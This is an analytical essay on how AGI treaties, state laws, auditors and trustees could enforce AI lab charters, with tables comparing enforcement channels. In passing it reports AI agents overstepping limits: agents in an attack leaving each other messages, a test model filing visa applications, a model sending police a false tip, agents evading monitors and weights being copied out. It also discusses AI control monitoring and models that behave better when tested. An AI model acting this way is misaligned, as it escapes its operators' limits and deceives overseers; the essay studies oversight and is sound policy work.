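### Three designs for an AGI treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes in some detail an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, though its author warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project.

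"CERN for AI" is a looser label for proposals that copy the physics laboratory. Some are for an academic laboratory that would give researchers computing power, and others are for a single secure site with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. CERN's convention gives the clearest idea of how such a body might enforce its rules.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants a treaty that stops the race instead of a joint project to win it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for the United States and China to lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored building. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the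 price of 16 H100s at very roughly $500,000.

| Plan | Who inspects | Who votes | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The project oversees large training runs elsewhere | US 52%; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and of founders | Loss of AI trade and benefits; shared kill switches |
| CERN's rules | No separate inspectors, but members' scientists work inside | One vote per member state | Disputes go to the ICJ; two-thirds of members can expel a state |
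| MIRI's draft | American and Chinese inspectors on site, plus short-notice inspections | US and China, by consensus | Extra limits, surrender of chips, sanctions, sabotage or attack |

In Forethought's plan, the voting rules would not let partners enforce the charter against the United States. Enforcement is one of the "major decisions" that need two-thirds of the votes, and everyone else together has at most 48%. The partners' protection is a second requirement, that two-thirds of the founders agree, which stops the United States from making a major decision alone. The draft treaty text at the end of the proposal omits that requirement and lets companies buy up to 23% of the equity as non-voting shares. If companies bought all of it and their shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just enough to make even major decisions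 alone.

The physical safeguards would therefore matter more than the votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, would be encrypted and split among the founding countries, and two-thirds of those countries would have to agree to decrypt them. Forethought includes these measures in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. They would work best before the seizure, because American engineers could disconnect a foreign kill switch on American soil, and a running model has to be in usable form somewhere.

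CERN's members have one vote each, so no country dominates. The members' scientists work on the machines every day and would be hard to deceive about what the laboratory was doing. But the main penalty is expulsion, which hurts only a state that needs the laboratory. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN decided to end its cooperation with Russia, which was an observer rather than a member. When the cooperation ended in November 2024, hundreds of scientists lost their access, but the war continued. A country that hosted an AGI project's data centres might even welcome expulsion if it could keep them.

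MIRI's draft is strict about declared training but weak on secret training. A declared run above the lower limit can't start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, have approved it in writing, so either government can stop it by withholding approval. But if China suspects a hidden American data centre, a "challenge inspection" requires consensus on the council, so the United States, as a council member, can block it. Once the council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

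The council would also need consensus to find that a member had broken the agreement, so neither founder could expect a formal ruling against the other. Each would rely on its own spies. The draft would let any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes, which the council would review afterwards. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and it overrides other treaties. Scher and colleagues justify the actions as self-defence, including against an attack that has not yet happened, which many international lawyers would dispute.

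A member could also leave on 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it kept no capacity to build superintelligence. This is a much better exit clause than the one the United States used in 1985, but it depends on the departing country letting foreigners remove its chips. In a later version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

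### What could partners withhold?

America's allies make AI chips and chipmaking equipment that it cannot yet replace. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. It needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. South Korean firms supply much of the memory that AI chips use, and German and Japanese firms supply optics and chemicals. Forethought suggests that these countries could threaten to stop selling to the United States, or to sell to China instead, unless the United States shared control of AGI.

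A cut-off would slow a project's growth but would not switch off the chips it already had. If a project doubles its computing power every year and its partners stop all deliveries, after a year it has half the computing power it expected. But if it needs only six months to finish, it ends up with 29% less computing power than expected and does about a sixth less computing over those six months. An embargo on lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already owned. ASML could shorten that delay by refusing to service those machines.

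The best test of an embargo so far is the one against China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell them its extreme ultraviolet machines. Yet in 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, bought weaker ones legally and smuggled others, so the embargo was never complete. An embargo against the United States would probably be incomplete too, and the United States already has far more chips.

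The United States is also reducing its dependence. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, at a factory the American government could take over in an emergency. Forethought recognises that allies would lose much of their bargaining power if the United States built up its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. Partners therefore have the most leverage before the project starts, and should use it then to get data centres built on their own territory. Dutch or Japanese officials could then cut the power to a data centre in their country even if the United States made its own chips.

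Energy would otherwise give treaty partners little leverage, since the United States generates nearly all of its own electricity. They would have more leverage through staff. AI researchers come from all over the world, and a partner government could ban its citizens from working for a project that had broken its charter. Many would stay anyway, and some would take American citizenship. But researchers who joined because several democracies were in charge might resign if one of those democracies took control, even without a government ban.

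All this assumes that the allies would dare to cut off the United States. Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion, and the Netherlands is in NATO. ASML also makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the American government could retaliate by stopping their export. A small country acting alone would probably give in before the United States did. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be harder to pressure, especially if its members had agreed in advance what would trigger a cut-off. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, which is sensible diplomacy but excludes the supplier that could withhold the most.

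### Threatening to sabotage the project

Rival states can threaten the host without having a contract with it. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if a rival tried to build an AI that could dominate a great power, that power would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that knowing this should deter everyone from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

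Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs design their successors without human help. The data centres would be too big and hot to hide underground easily, and most labs have poor security. A rival could start with covert sabotage and escalate through open cyberattacks to missiles, giving the other side chances to back down. Over time, both sides might prefer inspections to living with these threats.

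Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI's contribution to AI research increases gradually, so no single day marks the start of a recursion, and that a fast one might finish before anyone outside could respond. It also calls the argument about inspections circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that what rivals can observe, such as chips and data centres, doesn't reliably reveal how close a project is. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* also argues that red lines were clearer for nuclear weapons than they are for AI.

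Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts have a recursion taking months or years, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because everyone notices when a power grid goes down, while a recursion might look like ordinary work at a lab.

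The other big doubt is whether sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress, not stop it permanently. It warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation add that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even if they only make a state choose slower and safer methods.

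MAIM's proponents compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but that example is not reassuring. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, which probably delayed Iran. But they also ended inspections at those sites, and afterwards nobody outside Iran could say where its most highly enriched uranium was. After an attack on an AI project, a copy of the weights could be missing instead, and that is far easier to hide than uranium.

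Sabotage is also poorly suited to enforcing a charter because a rival attacks when it fears losing, whether or not the project has broken its promises. If an American project were about to win, China would have just as much reason to disable it even if it were fully complying with its charter. The threat of sabotage might slow the project down, but it would give the project's leaders no extra reason to stay faithful to the mission.

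## How would a guardian learn that the charter had been broken?

Unlike a rival state, which can send spies, an attorney general, a trustee or a judge must rely on what the project volunteers, what the law requires it to report, and what a subpoena or an inspector can obtain. So far, most of what outsiders know about AI labs has come from the labs themselves, but voluntary disclosure is a poor way to catch a lab that breaks its word.

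To check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise to stop competing with a careful rival, a guardian needs a list of OpenAI's models, including those still in training, and honest test results for each. It also needs to know how OpenAI's staff use the models, because using a model to design its successor brings AGI closer, but using it to answer customers' emails does not. Labs sometimes run their internal models with fewer safeguards than their public ones, as Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

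The guardian should also know who gives the models their instructions. OpenAI promises in its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Two or three executives could break that promise by giving private orders to a model that nobody else may use, and the model's test scores would still look normal.

Finally, the guardian needs to know how the project divides its computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got it. Until those people talked to Fortune, an outsider could not have known whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

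### What must a lab report, and to whom?

The table lists the main channels as they stood in early December 2026.

| Channel | Who receives the information | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53: risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | $1 million per violation |
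| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new state AI office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord: auditors | The company | No date for findings | None |
| Evaluators inside companies | The company, and the public if the company agrees | Set by contract | None |

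The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a lab to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts lives at imminent risk, the lab must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Most of the definition requires serious harm to have happened already. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided that this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so only this exception could have required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that agents leaving each other messages were disobeying the company, not deceiving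 it. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The summaries of risk from internal use are more promising, because they cover models the public has never seen. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and labs keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute.

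For a charter, the most useful clause in California's SB 53 may be the one that makes large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to pause training and then breaks that promise, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. However, the company can remove the promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing the breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

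New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it runs from when the lab determines that an incident has occurred, so a lab that is slow to decide gets more time (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state is still building the office that will read the reports, and made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Large developers will pay for the office through fees, so New York may be able to afford experts that a state budget would not cover (encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

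The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how a company can meet the Act's safety duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They have five days to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, have experts test a model, and fine a company with €50 billion in revenue up to €1.5 billion. But a lab that kept its best model for its own research could argue that it had never put that model on the market.

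### Auditors with no deadline

The newest channel comes from the White House accord, which six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed in September. On 3 December the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and aim to have independent directors review its compliance by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and a company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). President Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

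An auditor hired by the company also has a reason to keep the company happy. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. An AI auditor that finds a breach will have to tell its client, but the published list of deadlines doesn't require it to tell anyone else.

In October, the federal government also told labs to report incidents immediately, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's real website. The officials in charge called this duty "not optional", but their statement named no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Under a separate programme, companies can show national security agencies a model before release, but the agencies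 can't block the release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

A week after Anthropic's disclosure, three federal agencies published guidance with much better definitions than California's. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The agencies also want companies to report near-misses. Their definition would cover the visa applications and probably many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California, but the guidance is voluntary.

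Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped much in these cases. The model filed its first visa application in May, and Anthropic noticed in late September. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all of the delay therefore came before any reporting deadline would have started to run.

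### People on the inside

Evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems sooner. OpenAI has invited in four outside organisations, and METR has examined Anthropic's research from within. Such evaluators may well see more than any regulator does. But a contract sets the terms of their work, and the company can decline to renew it. Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's report, so a guardian reading the published version would have had to take its conclusions largely on trust.

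Banking has a stronger version, in which American regulators station government examiners with a legal right to see the books inside the largest banks. Even these examiners can become too deferential to the bank. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflicts of interest. The Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit, but her secret recordings of meetings suggested that some of her colleagues were reluctant to confront the bank.

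Employees know the most. Under the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "covered employee" may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people at the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. If the company punishes them for it, they can sue. Once they show that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

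SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts, but breaking a charter is often legal. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but the final law does not. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone for taking the same information to a newspaper, a shareholder or one of Anthropic's trustees.

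Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for these complaints and share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director a complaint accuses. The directors elected by Anthropic's trust should therefore hear some complaints that managers did not select for them.

### Who receives nothing?

California and New York both keep AI companies' incident reports out of public records (for New York, see Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). California may share the reports with its governor, its legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means Californian ones. Delaware's attorney general supervises OpenAI's nonprofit but has no right to see the reports. Anthropic's trustees have only the information rights in their own agreement. Shareholders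 can read the companies' published frameworks and, from 2027, California's annual summary, which doesn't name the companies. A judge sees only what the parties bring to court, and a treaty partner such as Japan has no right to see the reports.

Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would need no new law, and Delaware would gain the most from it.

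### Seventeen thousand actions in a weekend

Even with better access, an investigator could have too much to read. Spending one minute on each of the 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack would take about seven working weeks. Reading a sample would save time but could easily miss the breach. If 20 of those actions revealed it and the investigator read 500 at random, the chance of missing all 20 would be about 55%.

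The investigator also has to recognise what matters. OpenAI's own engineers failed to see that the agents' early messages were important. As a capability gap opens, fewer people outside the project will understand what its newest models are doing.

AI systems will also write more of the evidence. One agent may run an experiment and keep its log, while another summarises the log and drafts the report to the regulator. If the first agent leaves something out of the log, the summary and the report will omit it too. The federal guidance that Hoefer describes therefore calls for tamper-resistant logs. A lab could make its logs tamper-resistant by having its computers calculate a short code, called a hash, from each hour's records and send it to the guardian at once. The guardian can't read the records from the hash, but if somebody later changes even one character, the records will no longer produce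 the same hash. A hash can't show that the log was true or complete to begin with, so the software that records what agents do has to run somewhere the agents can't alter it.

Classification can keep evidence from a guardian entirely. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev 2026) reports that the federal programme for testing models before release uses a classified threshold. A state official without a security clearance can't learn which models have crossed it. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a lab's federal contract. A lab that worked mainly for the military might therefore have to give California very little information, even though a charter's limits on power would matter most in that situation.

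### Should the guardian have an AI of its own?

A guardian could have an AI model read through 17,000 actions quickly and pass the strangest few dozen to a person. Greenblatt and colleagues tested something similar in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs and deliberately hide a flaw in some of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 then rated how suspicious each program looked, so that people could check the most suspicious ones. This caught more of the flaws than checking at random would have.

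A weaker model gets worse at overseeing a stronger one as the gap in ability between them grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often the overseer would succeed if the stronger model led by 400 Elo points, a lead at which a chess player would expect to score about 91%. The overseer succeeded about 52% of the time when it judged a debate, but only 10% of the time when it had to find a backdoor in computer code. Searching a dishonest project's records is probably closer to the backdoor search.

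It does have some advantages that the players in those games lack. It can compare records from different places, such as the chip logs, the electricity bills and the staff's calendars, and a false story has to fit all of them. It can also concentrate on questions that are easy to check. For example, a weak model could use dates and signatures to check whether a safety committee approved a model before its release.

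Where the AI comes from matters as much as how good it is. The project's own model would understand the evidence best, but the project trained it and could have given it the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues worry about. Even an honest model might overlook whatever a related model overlooked when writing the records. And if the model ran on the project's computers, the project could watch which questions the guardian asked. The guardian could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own machines, though that model would probably be weaker than the project's own. A rival lab's model would be stronger, but the rival would want to see the evidence, so the guardian would need to run the model on computers the rival could not reach.

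The guardian could at least test the models that read its logs. Its staff could plant invented breaches in a copy of old logs and count how many each model finds. If the project's model kept missing breaches that a weaker model caught, the guardian should stop using the project's model. Such tests cover only the kinds of breach the staff can imagine, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

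### What may a lab keep secret?

Companies have decent reasons to withhold information. A full account of how a lab trains its models could save a competitor months of work, and spies would probably find a small state office easier to break into than the lab. A report on how agents evaded their monitors could help the next attacker. SB 53 lets companies remove such material from the documents they publish. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years, so an attorney general can still subpoena it.

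Companies also fear that officials will use what they report against them. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what the engineers knew and when is as valuable to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. California's suit against OpenAI will have confirmed that fear. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the federal task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This might well produce more reports, but a company could also report breaking its charter to escape the penalty.

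Aviation has a workable compromise. An American pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the act was deliberate or criminal or caused an accident. A similar rule for AI would protect a lab that promptly reported an agent's escape, but not a board that had knowingly decided to break the charter.

Inspectors could also check a lab's promises without telling the guardian how its models work. They would need security clearances and would face prosecution for leaks. They would read the raw records on the lab's premises, using their own AI if necessary, and report only on compliance. If the guardian asked whether the lab had trained a model without its safety committee's approval, the inspectors would answer yes or no and give the dates. Their report would leave out the model's design and give officials little embarrassing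 gossip.

This arrangement works well for promises with clear conditions but poorly for the stop-and-assist promise, because no record can show whether a rival qualifies. The guardian would have to see the evidence and judge for itself, or let the inspectors decide, which would in effect make them the guardian.

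## Which guardian's leverage survives a capability gap?

A guardian that finds a breach still has to make the project regret it. The economist Gary Becker set out how threats of this kind work in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). People who think about breaking a rule compare the gain with the penalty, and they discount the penalty by their chance of escaping it. For a charter, the threat of enforcement deters a breach when

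d × r × L > B

d is the chance that the guardian detects the breach, and r is the chance that a remedy then arrives in time. L is the loss the guardian can impose, and B is what the project gains from the breach.

Suppose a company would gain 40 by skipping a safety review it had promised (all numbers here are invented). Its guardian has an 80% chance of noticing and a 70% chance of then acting in time, and can impose a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56, so the company does better to keep its promise. Now suppose the company pulls far ahead of everyone else. The guardian's chances of noticing and of then acting in time each fall to 30%, it can impose a penalty of only 50, and the company would gain 200 by skipping the review. The expected penalty is now 0.3 × 0.3 × 50 = 4.5, too small to deter the company.

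Any one of those four changes alone would have ended deterrence. The lower chance of detection cuts the expected cost to 21, the slower remedy to 24 and the smaller penalty to 28, all below the original gain of 40. The larger gain of 200 exceeds the original expected cost of 56. A guardian also can't easily make up for poor detection and slow courts with harsher penalties. If the chances of detection and of a timely remedy are both 30%, the penalty would have to be more than 2,200 to outweigh a gain of 200.

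The model assumes that managers calculate coolly and care mainly about the company. Founders who believe that winning the race will save the world may value a breach so highly that no fine would deter them. But the threat of prison might deter a chief executive even when a fine on the company would not. The two probabilities are also the managers' own estimates, so a guardian that looks weak deters little even if it is strong.

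### How a lead changes the calculation

Detection gets harder because the usual ways of measuring AI stop working. In tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. A guardian who sees only public models may miss the trend altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public releases alone could suggest that progress jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

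Even a promise that includes a number can be hard to check. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the increase. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

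The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But a guardian who read only that statement would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had conceded in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

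Anthropic deserves some credit for this discrepancy coming out, because it let an evaluator read the private version. But the evaluator was there on the company's terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, partway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities. A guardian would need to know that split to enforce a promise like the one OpenAI made to its superalignment team. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

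As a company's lead grows, it has more to lose from punishment, because a shutdown would destroy more value and Europe's maximum fine is 3% of revenue. But the gain from a breach probably rises much faster than the fine. OpenAI, for example, has promised to stop competing with a careful rival. Keeping that promise means giving up almost nothing while AGI is a decade away, but could mean giving up the most valuable technology in history if the rival is a year from AGI.

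### Can a remedy arrive before it is too late?

A remedy is worth little once the project's position is irreversible, for instance because copies of a forbidden model have spread too widely to recall or nobody can challenge the project's lead. The guardian has to find the breach and complete its response before then.

That time may be shrinking. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on the company's capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, so one year now brings nearly two years of progress at the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, it found growth of 1.4 times the earlier rate. The table converts the length of some real proceedings into months of progress at the old pace.

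| Proceeding | Length in months | Progress at 1.4 times | Progress at 1.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey: news of the sale to injunction | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Steel seizure: seizure to Supreme Court ruling | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| California against OpenAI: disclosure to filing of the suit | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| *Drakes Landing*: suit to dismissal | 11 | 15 | 21 |
| Musk against OpenAI: federal suit to verdict | 21 | 29 | 40 |
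| Nicaragua against the United States: suit to judgment | 27 | 38 | 51 |

In the two fast cases, a judge could forbid a single public act without settling a difficult question of fact. A reckless training run would be harder for a court to stop, because it may be secret and its managers will bring experts to say that it is safe.

A second invented example shows how the pace affects r. Suppose that at the old pace a project would need 12 months after a breach to put itself beyond reach, and that detection and legal proceedings together are equally likely to take any length of time from 3 to 15 months. The remedy then arrives in time in 75% of cases. At 1.4 times the old pace, the project needs only 8.6 months, and the chance of a timely remedy falls to 46%. At 1.9 times, it falls to 28%. A fall in r from 0.7 to 0.3, as in the deterrence example, therefore requires only that the pace nearly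 double while the court works as slowly as before.

The doubling is uncertain, since METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed about three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant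 contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

If the true figure is 1.1, the guardian in the example still has a 66% chance of acting in time, and the gloomy conclusion mostly no longer holds. A figure well above that seems more likely for Anthropic, because METR had stronger evidence than it could publish, but is less certain for the industry. For a lawsuit, the pace over the whole case matters more than today's figure. A suit filed in December 2026 that takes as long as Musk's would end in September 2028. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of those research tasks in March and twice that share in October. Cotra argues that the acceleration could cause further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naive extrapolations are often wrong, but even a much slower version of this one would be too fast for a guardian who needs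 21 months.

Reports have the same problem. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

### The guardians before and after a gap

The next table applies the five tests to each guardian, first roughly as things stand and then after a large capability gap. The trustees are Anthropic's, and the shareholders are those of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). The entries for after a gap are less certain because they are judgments about something that has not happened.

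| Guardian | Standing | Information | Independence | Leverage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general, before | Good: they sue for the public | Fair: subpoenas, but companies resist | Fair: elected, but want to keep the company's jobs | Fair: injunctions, penalties | Fair: weeks for an injunction, months for a suit |
| Attorneys general, after | Same, unless Congress intervenes | Poor: few staff can interpret the records | Weaker: the state relies more on the company's taxes | Poor: penalties are tiny beside the gain | Poor: a suit outlasts several models |
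| Trustees, before | Not needed: they vote | Good on paper: a broad right to ask | Fair: no shares, but insiders can probably overrule them | Good: they replace directors | Good: a vote takes days |
| Trustees, after | Not needed, while their share keeps its vote | Fair: they depend on the company's experts and AI | Weaker: their advice comes from the company | Fair: the board still approves spending | Good: a vote still takes days |
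| Shareholders, before | Good if the company is listed | Poor: formal papers only | Poor: most profit from a breach | Poor: the safe harbor protects directors | Poor: a dismissal took 11 months |
| Shareholders, after | Slightly easier: dearer shares reach $2 million sooner | Poor: minutes can hide what AI agents did | Worse: the breach pays them more | Worse: the company needs less new capital | Worse: the same court, a faster lab |
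| Courts, before | Poor: a plaintiff needs an injury | Fair: evidence from both sides | Good: federal judges serve for life | Fair: officials usually obey | Fair: two months at best |
| Courts, after | Worse: secrecy hides the injury | Poor: only the project's experts understand it | Good, until the government packs the court | Poor if AI does the officials' work | Poor: appeals outlast the training run |
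| Treaty parties, before | Good if the treaty names a court | Fair: inspectors and spies | Fair: allies need the host's protection | Good: chips, machines, sites | Fair: a quick ban, a slow effect |
| Treaty parties, after | Same, while the host stays in | Poor: they see chips but not algorithms | Weaker: they want the host's AI | Fair: stockpiles replace imports | Poor: the project may finish first |

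Standing is the test that a capability gap affects least, although it has been disputed for decades in both charity law and treaty law. The trustees keep more of their leverage than the other guardians because they do not have to persuade a judge. That advantage depends on the rules that protect their vote.

### Punishing later or withholding now

Lawsuits, fines and sanctions punish a project after it has broken its promise. A guardian can also control something the project continues to need, such as a vote, a permit, a supply of chips or the work of its staff, which changes the project's incentives in a way that a bigger fine cannot.

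A rule could bar a lab from starting a large training run until an inspector signs a permit. The lab has to come to the inspector, so the inspector can spot an open breach without investigating. If the inspector refuses, the run doesn't start, so the remedy comes before the harm. Both d and r are close to one, and L is at least as large as the gain from the run because the lab loses the run itself. If the lab is willing to train without a permit, secretly or openly, the guardian again has to detect and punish the breach. A permit is therefore strongest when other people refuse to help an unlicensed lab. An airline that loses its operating certificate stops flying at once, partly because its pilots and insurers would also be in trouble if it continued.

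Consent that a project needs only once, such as the attorneys general's agreement to OpenAI's reorganisation, gives a guardian much less leverage than consent the project has to renew.

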